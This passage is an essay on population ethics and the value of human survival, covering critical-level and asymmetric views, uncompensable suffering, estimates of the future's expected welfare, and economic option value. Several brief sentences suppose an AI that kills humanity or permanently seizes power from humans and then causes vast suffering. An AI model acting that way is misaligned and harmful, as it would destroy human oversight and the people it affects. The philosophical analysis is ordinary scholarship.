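| Total view | Count lifetime welfare as it is | +35 |
| Critical-level view, with a neutral level of 40 | Subtract 40 | −5 |
| Extra weight on suffering | Multiply negative lifetimes by 5 | −5 |
| Strict asymmetry | Count only negative lifetimes | −10 |

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) write a population's value on the critical-level view as the sum of w − c, where w is each person's lifetime welfare and c is the neutral level. One reason to set c above zero is to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's implication that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population with wonderful lives. A critical-level view avoids this because each of the barely good lives counts as a loss.

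The drawback of critical levels is that they lead to what philosophers call a sadistic conclusion. With a critical level of 40, adding 100 people at +30 lowers the value of the world by 1,000, while adding five people at −100 lowers it by only 700, so adding the five miserable lives would be better. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, treats this as a strong reason to reject critical levels, along with their implication that a future full of lives barely worth living would be no better than extinction.

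The average view ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, when a large enough population exists whatever we do, this view gives the same ranking as a critical-level view whose neutral level is the average welfare of that population. They argue that the real background population, which includes past people and animals, is much larger than the present human one. Its average welfare can change whether a human future counts as better or worse than extinction. If most animals so far have had bad lives, the neutral level is negative, and a human future of slightly bad lives would count as an improvement because it raises the average.

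The last two rows of the table reflect an asymmetry between happiness and suffering. On the milder version, relieving suffering matters more than creating happiness, and the imagined future is worse than extinction if it matters more than 4.5 times as much. On the strict version, creating happy people adds nothing, so the best possible future is only as good as extinction. Rozendal argues that uncertainty between the total view and asymmetric views makes it hard to value even a single, fully described future. The amounts at stake on both views grow with the population, so a larger future increases the disagreement without making either view outweigh the other. With 50% credence in the total view and 50% in the strict asymmetry, the imagined future would be worth +12.5 per person, but only if a unit of value means the same thing on both views, which is disputed.

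### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

A more extreme view is that some lives are so terrible that no amount of happiness for others could make up for them. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives this view from premises many people find plausible, although he does not endorse it.

Two of the premises carry most of the argument:

- Some number of lives of unbroken agony, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
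- However many happy people one adds to a world, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes the world worse overall.

Mogensen also assumes that one of any two populations is at least as good as the other, that this ranking is transitive, and that people who exist either way don't affect the comparison.

Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten quadrillion. This contradicts the first premise, and the same reasoning works for any number in place of a million. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any given number of happy ones. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy ones too.

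If that is right, and at least one more person is sure to live such a life, it would be better if nobody were ever born again. A higher discount rate would not change this conclusion, because it would only reduce the weight given to the suffering, and happiness could not offset the suffering however small that weight became.

Mogensen considers several ways out. One is to define a tortured life so extremely that perhaps nobody will ever live one. Another is to deny that every pair of populations can be compared, but this still leaves the weaker conclusion that some large number of tortured lives cannot be compensated for. If that number is ten billion and the future holds 10²⁸ people, an estimate he cites, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below one in a billion billion to keep the expected number below ten billion.

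Rejecting one of the two main premises is more effective. Supporters of the total view already reject the first, since on their view enough slightly bad lives are worse than any fixed number of terrible ones. Rejecting the second means holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. This would also affect how one judges the present world. Mogensen cites estimates that 20 billion chickens and 10,000 trillion ants are alive at any time. If most animals have slightly bad lives, their numbers could make the world bad overall, unless the best human lives are among those that cannot be outweighed.

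He also questions a popular source of support for the extreme view. Many readers of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers object to using the child, since his own reaction disappears when he imagines that she lives in a distant country and the city's happiness no longer depends on her suffering. A ranking of outcomes also does not by itself determine what people should do, so they could have strong reasons to preserve humanity even if they accepted the argument.

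### Would humanity's future be good?

The most detailed attempt to estimate whether the future's expected value is positive or negative is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, which starts from the total view. They assume that nearly all future beings will live in space, because it has room for far more of them than Earth. Their two methods give different answers.

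The first method extrapolates from the present. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite surveys in which more than half the population of nearly every country reports being very or rather happy. They also cite a study that sampled Americans' moods during the day and found an average of 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for 1.7% of deaths in the United States. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that this evidence is only moderate. People may be too optimistic when they look back on their lives, and some whose lives contain more suffering than happiness may stay alive because of family obligations or fear of hell. The average of 65 shows positive welfare only if a neutral mood scores below 65.

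William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) discusses later research that asked people which parts of their day they would skip if they could. He concludes that most people have lives with positive welfare but that a significant minority do not. The skipping question usefully asks about particular experiences instead of life as a whole. However, people might skip an hour because it is dull or they are impatient for the next one, and a sample of ordinary days can miss rare periods of extreme suffering.

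Animals make the extrapolation much less certain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are three to four farmed land animals, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and at least 100 million insects and spiders. They think that factory-farmed animals probably have lives not worth living. Wild animals might too, because most belong to species whose young mostly die soon after birth. Some of these judgements are contested. Mogensen cites the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who rate the lives of American chickens raised for meat as worth living but those of caged laying hens and most pigs as worse than death.

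In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate, whether spreading today's mix of life into space has positive or negative expected value depends on how much each animal counts. The value is positive if they weight animals by their number of neurons, because happy humans dominate the sum, but negative if they use the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominate. For an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person, taking the square root raises its weight from a millionth of a person's to a thousandth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in several other inputs, including the welfare of insects and the chance that humans will eventually improve wild animals' lives, and changing these could also reverse the result.

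Brauner and Grosse-Holz's second method is to consider what future people, or whatever other agents are in control, will want. These agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, things we regard as neutral, or the exact opposite of what we would want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is very unlikely, because few people want suffering for its own sake. Agents with good values would devote enormous resources to producing happiness, while indifferent agents would devote almost none to producing misery. The good futures would therefore be better than the bad ones are bad, even if good futures were no more common. In the fifty-year example, replacing the good future's +1 with +5 makes expected welfare after year 50 positive, and survival is better than extinction at every discount rate.

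This argument depends on indifferent futures being close to neutral. Factory farming is a reason to doubt that, since people created it to get cheap meat and most of them have no wish to harm animals. Future agents might create vast numbers of conscious digital workers and pay as little attention to their welfare. Evolution may also have made pain stronger than pleasure, because a fatal injury reduces an animal's reproductive success more than any single meal increases it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that designed minds need not share this bias and that a little concern for them could prevent most of their suffering. They conclude that expected value is positive on a majority, "but not overwhelming majority", of views that judge outcomes by welfare, and negative on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering. They count the option of deciding later against settling space as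 a small additional benefit.

The second method is a better guide to the distant future, which is unlikely to contain the same farms and insects in the same proportions as today. But it relies on a guess about motives instead of measurable quantities, and nobody has a record of other civilisations to check that guess against.

### Is extinction worth zero?

The comparison so far has assumed that nothing of value follows humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that its calculations do not need the value after a civilisation-ending event to be exactly zero, only very small compared with the alternatives. Ignoring that value is reasonable when survival is worth a great deal. But when good and bad futures nearly cancel out, as they do in the fifty-year example at a discount rate of 1.4%, even a small value after extinction can determine the ranking.

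Other agents might take humanity's place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider another species evolving a technological civilisation on Earth, extraterrestrials settling the space that humans would have used, and an AI that outlasts the people who made it. If a successor appears with probability a and its future is worth V, the gain from human survival is W − a × V. In the fifty-year example, W is −112 at a discount rate of 0.5%. If extinction had an even chance of leading to a successor whose future was twice as bad, survival and extinction would have the same expected value.

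Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a successor to be worse by human standards, because it would probably share fewer of our values. This makes extinction less attractive to someone who thinks a human future would be bad. For someone who thinks a human future would be good, a successor makes the loss from extinction smaller if its future is good but less so than ours, and larger if its future is bad.

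The timing of the replacement matters as much as its values. A new technological species might take many millions of years to evolve. With a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, welfare even 100,000 years from now has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the successor would count for almost nothing. But an AI that killed everyone could start creating conscious digital minds immediately, and their welfare would count. Preventing that kind of extinction could therefore be worthwhile even for someone who would see no benefit in deflecting an asteroid.

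Wild animals would also survive most catastrophes that killed all humans. So far, humans have affected them mainly by destroying habitat, which has reduced their numbers. Human extinction would let those numbers recover, which would add much suffering if the animals' lives are bad on average and bring a large benefit if they are good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a surviving humanity might one day learn to improve these lives, or find and relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. This gives even people who care mainly about suffering a reason to want humanity to survive.

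Some philosophers think that humanity's survival has value beyond anyone's welfare. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art are. Samuel Scheffler thinks our reasons to continue the chain of generations do not come only from the goodness of future lives. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard hold that extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for later generations. All four add the condition that future people should flourish, or at least have lives worth living.

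Fanciullo argues against adding any such value. He compares extinction, in which people simply stop having children, with two endless futures, one of lives barely worth living and one of lives barely not worth living. He expects nearly everyone to rank the first future above extinction and the second below it. He then turns the good lives into bad ones, one at a time, and at some point survival stops being better than extinction.

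If humanity's special value stops making survival better than extinction as soon as total welfare falls below zero, it is only a tie-breaker. If it stops later, its defenders have to say how much suffering it can outweigh, and Fanciullo thinks any particular answer would be arbitrary. They might say instead that survival and extinction are only roughly comparable over some range, much as neither Bach nor Einstein was clearly the greater genius. But the boundary of that range would be just as hard to justify.

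The argument shows that nobody has a principled way to choose the weight, but not that the weight is zero. People trade off values such as liberty and safety without being able to name an exact rate. In the fifty-year example, with a discount rate of 0.5%, humanity's existence would need a special value of 0.56 a year, more than half of all present human welfare, to make survival as good as extinction. If that value disappears in the bad future, as the conditions set by Frick and the others suggest, the figure rises to 0.91.

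## Is option value a separate objective or part of expected welfare?

Survival may lead to a future worse than extinction, but survivors might foresee it and change course, or stop. Survival is then worth more than a simple average over good and bad futures, because people would cut some of the bad ones short. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about wild land worked out how to calculate this gain. In their method, option value is part of expected welfare, although most models of extinction risk leave it out.

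### Irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower a project's net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Their argument applies when a choice is irreversible and the person making it would know more by waiting.

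Suppose a government can drain a valley for farmland now, or leave it wild and decide again in ten years. Farming would be worth 10 over the first ten years and 60 after that. The wild valley would be worth nothing over the first ten years, then 100 if its plants have medical uses and nothing if they don't. The two cases are equally likely, and botanists will know which is true by the end of the ten years.

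| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drain the valley now | 70 |
| Keep it wild for ever | 50 |
| Keep it wild for ten years, then drain it whatever the botanists find | 60 |
| Keep it wild for ten years, then decide | 80 |

Waiting and then deciding is worth 80, because the government keeps the valley if the plants are useful and farms it if they aren't. A conventional analysis compares only the first two rows, so a government that relies on it drains the valley. Draining it now gives up 80, not just the 50 that permanent preservation would be worth.

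The result depends on irreversibility and learning. It doesn't require risk aversion, because the government in this example cares only about expected values. If the government could restore the valley at no cost, it could start farming now and still respond to the botanists' findings. If the botanists were going to learn nothing, waiting would be worth at most 60, and draining the valley now would be the best plan.

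In an all-or-nothing choice like this one, the prospect of learning can only make the government more willing to wait. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value no longer hold when development can be partial. For example, a planner who expects to find a remedy later may have reason to accept more damage now. Most existential-risk policy decisions are matters of degree, such as how much to spend on vaccines, so the prospect of learning does not automatically justify a bigger budget.

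Few researchers have measured how much quasi-option value matters. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes two attempts with very different results. Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's forests justified conserving more of them, but that this uncertainty mattered considerably less than how one values the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In 2008, Corrigan and colleagues reported a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The cost of committing immediately, instead of waiting a year to learn more, came to over 75% of the average amount respondents would pay. A small survey about hypothetical payments is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that analysts need to estimate the effect case by case.

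### What economists mean by option value

Arrow and Fisher called the gain from learning "quasi-option value", because "option value" already had another meaning. In 1964, Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people will pay to keep a park or a railway open in case they want to use it, even if they never do. Economists later defined option value in this sense as the most someone would pay for guaranteed access, minus the benefit they expect from it.

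Suppose a woman has an even chance of wanting to make a visit that would be worth $100 to her. Her expected benefit is $50. If she would pay $55 now to be sure of access, the option value is $5, which comes from her attitude to risk, not from learning. If she would want to visit only in years when she was well off and money mattered less to her, she might pay just $45, making the option value −$5.

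A separate line of research dealt with business investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) notes that firms usually cannot recover what they have invested but can often delay investing until they know more about prices and costs. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) compares the opportunity to invest to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm that builds a factory today loses the chance to see first whether the price of its product will fall. Economists call the value of that chance real-option value, and losing it is part of the cost of building now.

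Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and real-option value are the same. In his account, both equal the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the best choice before learning. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that they can differ, extending a correction that Mensink and Requate published in 2005.

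Traeger defines quasi-option value as what learning adds if the government waits in any case, which in the valley example is 80 − 60 = 20. He defines real-option value as the value of being able to wait and learn minus the value of the best choice the government could make once and for all today, which is 80 − 70 = 10. Fisher cancels the payoff from acting immediately, which is valid only if the government would have waited even without learning, but in this example it would have drained the valley.

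The difference can lead to a wrong decision. Draining the valley is worth 20 more than keeping it wild forever, and the quasi-option value is also 20, so a government that compared only these two numbers would think the choice didn't matter. It would miss the further 10 it could gain by postponing the farm instead of giving it up. Real-option value includes that gain, and waiting is better whenever it is positive.

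### The option to stop

When the decision is about human survival, extinction takes the place of draining the valley. Let V be the value of survival if humanity carries on whatever happens, with extinction worth zero. A fixed plan to continue is worth E[V], the average of V over all possible futures. An adaptive plan continues in the good futures and stops, at no cost, in the bad ones, so it is worth E[max(V, 0)]. Option value is the difference between the adaptive plan and the better of the two fixed plans, which are to continue and to stop now:

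**Option value = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)**

This is real-option value applied to survival. It can't be negative, because in every possible future the adaptive plan does at least as well as either continuing or stopping.

Suppose the future will be worth either +100 or −300, with equal chances, and extinction is worth zero. Continuing regardless has an expected value of −100, so the better fixed plan is extinction now. But if people will find out which future they are in and can stop in time, survival is worth 50, the average of 100 and zero. Option value is the gain over the better fixed plan, so it is also 50. Quasi-option value is the same here because the example puts no value on the time before people learn.

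If every possible future is good, the option to stop is worth nothing. Models in which survivors always have lives worth living can therefore leave it out, but they may still omit options to make the future better. If people could turn the −300 future into one worth +20 instead of ending it, survival would be worth 60. In practice, people would be much more likely to reform a bad future than to choose extinction.

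### How reliable does the exit have to be?

So far, people in a bad future always stop. Let the exercise probability q be the chance that they in fact do so. The value of survival in the two-future example is then

**50 − 150 × (1 − q)**

which is positive only if q is more than two thirds. At a q of one half, survival is worth −25. The chance of an exit has made survival less bad than the fixed plan's −100, but not better than extinction.

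The worse the worst future is, the more reliable the exit must be. If the bad future is worth −3,000 instead of −300, a perfect exit still gives survival a value of 50, because nobody lives through the bad future. But q must now exceed about 97%. Option value is therefore least dependable against suffering risks, where even a small chance that people will fail to stop can outweigh everything gained in the good futures.

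Delay and mistakes reduce the value further. If people in the bad future suffer a loss of 60 before they stop, survival is worth 20 instead of 50, even with a perfectly reliable exit. People might also end a good future by mistake or through malice. Rozendal notes in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis, that a small group of ambitious people could also use an option to end humanity when the future looks overwhelmingly positive. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will end the good future, q must exceed 70% instead of two thirds.

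The timing of the exit also matters. In the fifty-year example, welfare is +1 a year for fifty years and then either +1 or −3 a year forever, with equal probability. If the bad future is not completely locked in, and people who reach it stop immediately with probability q, the value of survival rises by 1.5q × e^(−50r)/r, where r is the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value of survival with no exit | Value added by an exit if q is 0.5 | Value of survival with the exit | Lowest q at which survival is as good as extinction |
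|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −902 | +713 | −189 | 63% |
| 0.5% | −112 | +117 | +5 | 48% |
| 1.4% | close to 0 | +27 | +27 | close to 0% |
| 2% | +13 | +14 | +27 | 0% |

At 0.5%, the exit is worth 117 compared with carrying on regardless. But an official who would otherwise have preferred extinction gains only about 5, because extinction is worth zero, while carrying on is worth −112. At 2%, carrying on is the better of these two fixed plans, so the official gains the full 14. The option value of survival is hard to interpret unless the author says which fixed plan it is measured against.

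This example also separates the value of learning from the value of time. With a perfect exit and a discount rate of 0.5%, survival is worth 122. The first fifty years contribute 44 of this, which people would get even if they had committed to stopping at year 50 without learning anything. The other 78 is quasi-option value, which comes from being able to continue if the future turns out to be good.

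### Can learning make things worse?

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it to make a choice. This is because they could always ignore the information and do what they would have done anyway, which would leave their expected utility unchanged. If they instead choose the best action given what they learn, they do at least as well in every case, and so at least as well on average. They do strictly better on average if there is some chance that the information will lead them to a better action.

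Good's theorem assumes that the information is free and that the person updates their probabilities correctly. It also assumes that whoever chooses after learning has the same aims as the person deciding whether to wait. This last assumption is natural for an investor who waits a year to see what happens to prices, but much less safe for humanity, because most of the people who would exercise the option have not been born.

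Suppose that in the two-future example, the later generation wants exactly the opposite of what we want. It ends the future we would value at +100 and continues the one we would value at −300. Survival is then worth −150, compared with −100 if the later generation learned nothing and continued in either case. Its knowledge makes survival worse by our values, even though it uses that knowledge perfectly well by its own.

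Later agents with aims opposite to ours are an extreme case. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that giving later agents more choices can be harmful if those agents have bad values or poor judgement, but they think the option to decide, for altruistic reasons, against settling space is very unlikely to have negative value. That would require altruistic people to hold back in exactly the cases where we would have wanted them to go ahead.

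We can benefit from leaving a choice to later people even if they don't share all of our aims. In another of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's examples, we care about only one thing, while our descendants care equally about that and two others. We might still get more of what we want by letting them decide, because they will know far more about the universe and be better at making decisions. Whether we would depends on how much better informed they are and how far their other aims conflict with ours.

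### Keeping options open when values are uncertain

Bostrom's 2013 argument is mainly about learning what is valuable, rather than learning facts about which future we are in. He thinks we may be deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, so we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability, so we have reason to prevent one even before we know what we should steer towards.

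Much like the official who judges the asteroid survey by option value, William MacAskill argued in 2014 that survival leaves the choice open. Humanity can always choose extinction later or, more realistically in his view, greatly reduce its population.

Rozendal breaks Bostrom's argument into premises and objects to the step from moral uncertainty to great option value. Uncertainty and irreversibility create great option value only if somebody is also able and willing to act on new information. Humanity must survive to use its power wisely, but survival doesn't ensure that it will. Rozendal acknowledges that Bostrom never says it does. Bostrom's argument covers permanent dictatorships as well as extinction, so the objection is more damaging to the narrower claim that survival alone has great option value.

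How strong a reason someone has to leave the decision to later generations depends heavily on what they are uncertain about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare someone who expects future people to be good but is unsure how much weight suffering deserves with someone who doubts that future people will be altruistic at all. The first person has a strong reason to defer, because later generations may understand ethics better. The second has no such reason, because they doubt the altruism of the people who would decide.

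Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for space settlement. They give equal credence to two moral views and, independently, to two kinds of agent who might control the future, so each combination has a probability of one quarter.

| Moral view that turns out to be right | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering has priority | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide against settling space |
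| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | +100 |

The expected value is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it, because the good agents avoid the loss of 10. If indifferent agents also stopped whenever we would want them to, the expected value would be +25. The option adds only 2.5 of a possible 28.75, because most of the potential gain is in futures whose rulers would not use it.

They also built a rough model in which the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, in arbitrary units, and option value is 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, a perfect exit would be worth about 0.22. Their figure is about a third of that, so it is roughly equivalent to assuming a one-in-three chance that the option is exercised. Both numbers depend on their guesses about how future agents will behave.

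Moral learning is also harder to identify than learning whether a plant has medical uses, where everyone can agree on what would count as finding out. When a later generation changes its moral views, we may not be able to tell whether it has discovered something or merely drifted away from us. Bostrom's argument depends on at least some of these changes being improvements. People who deny that there are moral facts can still accept this if, for example, they want to be guided by whatever they would value after careful reflection. They then need reason to think that their descendants' reflection would lead to similar conclusions.

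### Is the option already in the sum?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in a footnote that option value is not a separate kind of value, because a perfect calculation of expected value would already include it. The two-future example supports this. If people will always stop in the bad future, there is a 50% chance of a future worth +100 and a 50% chance of one worth zero. The expected value of 50 already includes the benefit of being able to stop, so adding another 50 for option value would count that benefit twice.

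This also holds for W, the expected discounted welfare of all possible futures. In some of those futures people foresee a danger and avoid it, and in others they foresee it and do nothing. An analyst who gives each future the right probability has fully accounted for what people might learn and how they might respond.

Environmental economists reached the same conclusion about quasi-option value. The OECD chapter quotes Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who call it "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures", not part of what people value in a natural resource. A planner who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate it.

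Humanity's freedom to choose might be valuable even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose two futures contain exactly the same lives, except that in one of them people could have changed course but never wanted to. If having the choice makes those people's lives better, W should already count that as part of their welfare. If the choice matters without making a difference to anyone's life, W is incomplete. But that is a claim about the value of freedom, and the economic theory of option value doesn't support it. Bostrom and MacAskill's arguments don't need this claim, since they value the option for what later people might do with it.

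The footnote is therefore right about a perfect calculation, but actual calculations often assume a fixed plan. Many economic models of extinction risk have a planner who chooses once and learns nothing afterwards. Option value is a useful correction to these models and can change which policy comes out best.

For example, suppose the utility function has a ceiling of 7, present welfare is 6, and a tenfold rise in consumption would bring it to 6.9. A new technology would make everyone ten times richer but has a 10% chance of killing them all. If the choice is now or never, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.21, which is better than staying at 6. But suppose ten years of research would show for certain whether the technology was deadly. People could then adopt it only if it was safe, so waiting would be worth about 6.66 at a discount rate of 2%. Waiting would be better than gambling now even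 if the research took 67 years. In a model that allows only one decision, the gamble would still rank first, because the model leaves out the option of waiting.

The correction requires estimates of what people will learn and how they will respond, and these estimates often don't exist. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if people in the past had tried to judge the value of the long-term future, they might not have considered that animals matter morally or known that there was a universe to settle. Later generations may make equally important discoveries that we cannot name or assign probabilities to. The OECD chapter argues that waiting can still be useful when probabilities are unknown, because better information about them may emerge.

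In these cases, option value can serve as a rule of thumb. When two policies look about equally good, the rule favors the one that later people could more easily reverse. It doesn't require a full list of possible futures, and it counteracts the tendency of fixed-plan models to treat today's knowledge as final. But it doesn't determine how much keeping a choice open is worth, so the official with the asteroid survey can't use it to decide whether to give up $1.2 billion worth of bednets.

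A rule that favours reversible policies is also harder to apply when more than one outcome is irreversible. The OECD chapter discusses this problem for climate change, where delaying action avoids irrecoverable spending but allows more irreversible warming. Similarly, survival avoids the irreversible loss of extinction but leaves open the possibility of a permanent dictatorship, and the rule does not determine which danger deserves more weight.

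*Maxipok* is Bostrom's name for the stronger rule that people who care equally about all generations should concentrate on reducing existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this rule that many other actions can also substantially affect the long-term future. Such actions can also affect which options remain open. For example, a world constitution that expires after thirty years and one that nobody can ever amend might carry the same risk of extinction but leave later people with very different choices.

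## Would later generations stop or avoid a bad future?

In the two-future example, where survival leads to either +100 or −300, survival is better than extinction only if people have more than a two-thirds chance of stopping the bad future. Critics of the option-value argument doubt that people would be anywhere near that reliable, especially in the worst futures.

### What has to go right

To leave a bad future, people have to find out that it is bad, care enough to act, agree on what to do and still have the power to do it. If each had an independent 80% chance, q would be only 41%. For q to reach two thirds, each would need a chance of just over 90%. In practice the four are likely to be correlated, since a society with free debate and an accountable government has a better chance of meeting all of them. If they always occurred together, q would be 80%.

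Harm is hardest to notice when the victims cannot complain. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought note that mistreated groups brought about much of past moral progress by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can do none of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future people might also design conscious software that never complains, even if the way they use it is wrong. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that people at every stage of moral change tend to think their current values are obviously correct, so a society could do great harm without suspecting it.

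People who know about a harm may still not care enough to stop it. Getting richer may not make them more generous, even though extra luxuries are worth little to somebody who already has plenty. Forethought's essay estimates that the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without shrinking their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Future technology may also give the rich new things to want for themselves, such as much longer lives.

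Coordination is difficult because a few people can undo what everyone else has agreed. If humanity decided for moral reasons not to settle space, it would have to resist strong economic incentives and make sure no group went anyway. If a thousand groups could launch a settlement, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back would be only 37%.

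Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that later generations have to pass a threshold on all of these counts, and that modest progress may achieve nothing. A civilisation kinder and better informed than ours still could not keep humanity out of space if it could not restrain its most reckless members.

### Milder ways out

People can stop or avoid a bad future without ending humanity or killing anyone. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's analysis, they would only have to decide not to settle space, or not to settle more of it. Because Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect nearly all future beings to live in space, that decision would still prevent most of the harm they are worried about.

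Partly reforming a bad future can add more expected value than ending it if people are more likely to do so. Suppose that people in the −300 future have a 5% chance of ending it, but a 60% chance of reforming it enough to raise its value to −50. Survival would be worth −92.5 if ending it were the only option, and −25 if reform were the only option. Rozendal points out that altruists would have reason to choose extinction only if they could cause it but had no other way to improve the future much, which is unlikely.

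People today can also make later changes easier. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founding agreements were explicitly interim, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Negotiations on permanent terms began after five years, and those terms took effect four years later.

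If a bad institution has an expiry date, its opponents need less coordination to end it, because they only have to block its renewal. An expiry date also puts good institutions at risk, and it doesn't constrain a ruler strong enough to ignore it.

Delay is another mild option. MacAskill suggests international restrictions on using resources in space, which could be temporary or could begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Delay is most useful before an irreversible step, such as launching a settlement ship at close to the speed of light, which a government could not recall a century later.

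### Why the worst futures may have no exit

Rozendal argues that people who were able and willing to change a bad future would probably have a good one anyway. Most of the bad futures that worry him come from a humanity that is powerful but unwise or badly coordinated. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar point about settling space. People altruistic enough to forgo settlement on moral grounds would probably settle space in a fairly good way, whereas most of the harm would come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not want to stop.

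*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several versions of this objection. One is by Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethical views that give priority to preventing the worst outcomes. He thinks most expected suffering comes from futures in which something unexpectedly passes a point of no return and compassionate people lose control. In his view, if we prevent extinction now and leave the prevention of suffering to our descendants, people will act on suffering-focused ethics only in futures that thoughtful altruists already control, where it is least needed.

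The same post quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who describes two ways this could happen. People might settle space before they have thought carefully about what they want to achieve there. Coordination would then be very slow, since a message to a settlement a thousand light years away takes a thousand years to arrive. Alternatively, AI systems might permanently take power from humans and then cause suffering on a vast scale.

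If this objection is correct, using an average exercise probability for all bad futures is misleading. Suppose that two bad futures are equally likely, one worth −20 and the other −1,000, and that people have a 90% chance of leaving the first and a 5% chance of leaving the second. Applying the average, 47.5%, to both futures would imply that the option to leave removes nearly half of the expected loss. It removes less than 7%, because people are unlikely to leave the future where the loss is large.

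The same problem affects Brauner and Grosse-Holz's modelled option value of 0.07. People would gain roughly that much from a one-in-three chance of leaving any bad future, however bad. On the same bell curve, they would gain as much by always leaving the mildest three fifths of bad futures and never the worst two fifths. This second pattern fits Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument better, and it would give no protection against suffering risks.

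The objection wrongly treats a society's character as fixed. The 2023 post suggests that people who were able and willing to fix a terrible world would not have let it become so terrible. But societies that practised slavery for centuries later abolished it, so people may still reform a bad society. That reform took a very long time, however, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. A regime that ruled the whole world would face no outside pressure.

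The post concludes that people should put some effort into preventing the worst outcomes instead of trusting later generations to avoid them. It does not recommend making extinction more likely.

### Doubt about morality and doubt about who will rule

The option is worth more to somebody with moral doubts than to somebody who doubts that good people will rule. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's invented example, which assumes even odds on both the moral question and whether good people will rule, the option raises the expected value of settling space only from −3.75 to −1.25. To show how the two kinds of doubt interact, the table below keeps their values, varies the odds, and gives the chance of good agents that would make the expected value zero.

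| Chance that preventing suffering has priority | Chance of good agents needed without the option | Chance of good agents needed with the option |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 51% |
| 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 95% | even certainty is not enough | 95% |

The people for whom the option matters most also need to be the most confident that good agents will exercise it. For example, someone might be 95% confident that preventing suffering has priority. If she is certain that good agents will be in control, the option raises the expected value from −4.5 to +5, enough to change her mind about whether humanity should settle space. But if she thinks there is even a 10% chance that indifferent agents will be in control, the expected value falls to about −5.

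Gloor was replying to people who thought that even a 1% to 20% credence in the value of creating happiness was enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. Under Brauner and Grosse-Holz's values, somebody with a 20% credence would also have to be about 80% sure that future agents would be good. The values are made up, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the loss of 100 under indifferent agents will dominate the calculation unless such agents are unlikely or much less harmful than the example assumes.

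Gloor nevertheless thinks that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. He gives three reasons:

- Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after long and careful reflection, and our descendants could reduce it.
- They will know more about the world, and may discover that failing to act would allow more suffering than we now realise.
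- If many people come to value creating happiness, the future may turn out better by that standard than it looks today.

The last of these could be important, because people who valued happiness would presumably work to create it. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's example with even odds, the expected value with the option would become positive if the best outcome were worth more than 105 instead of 100.

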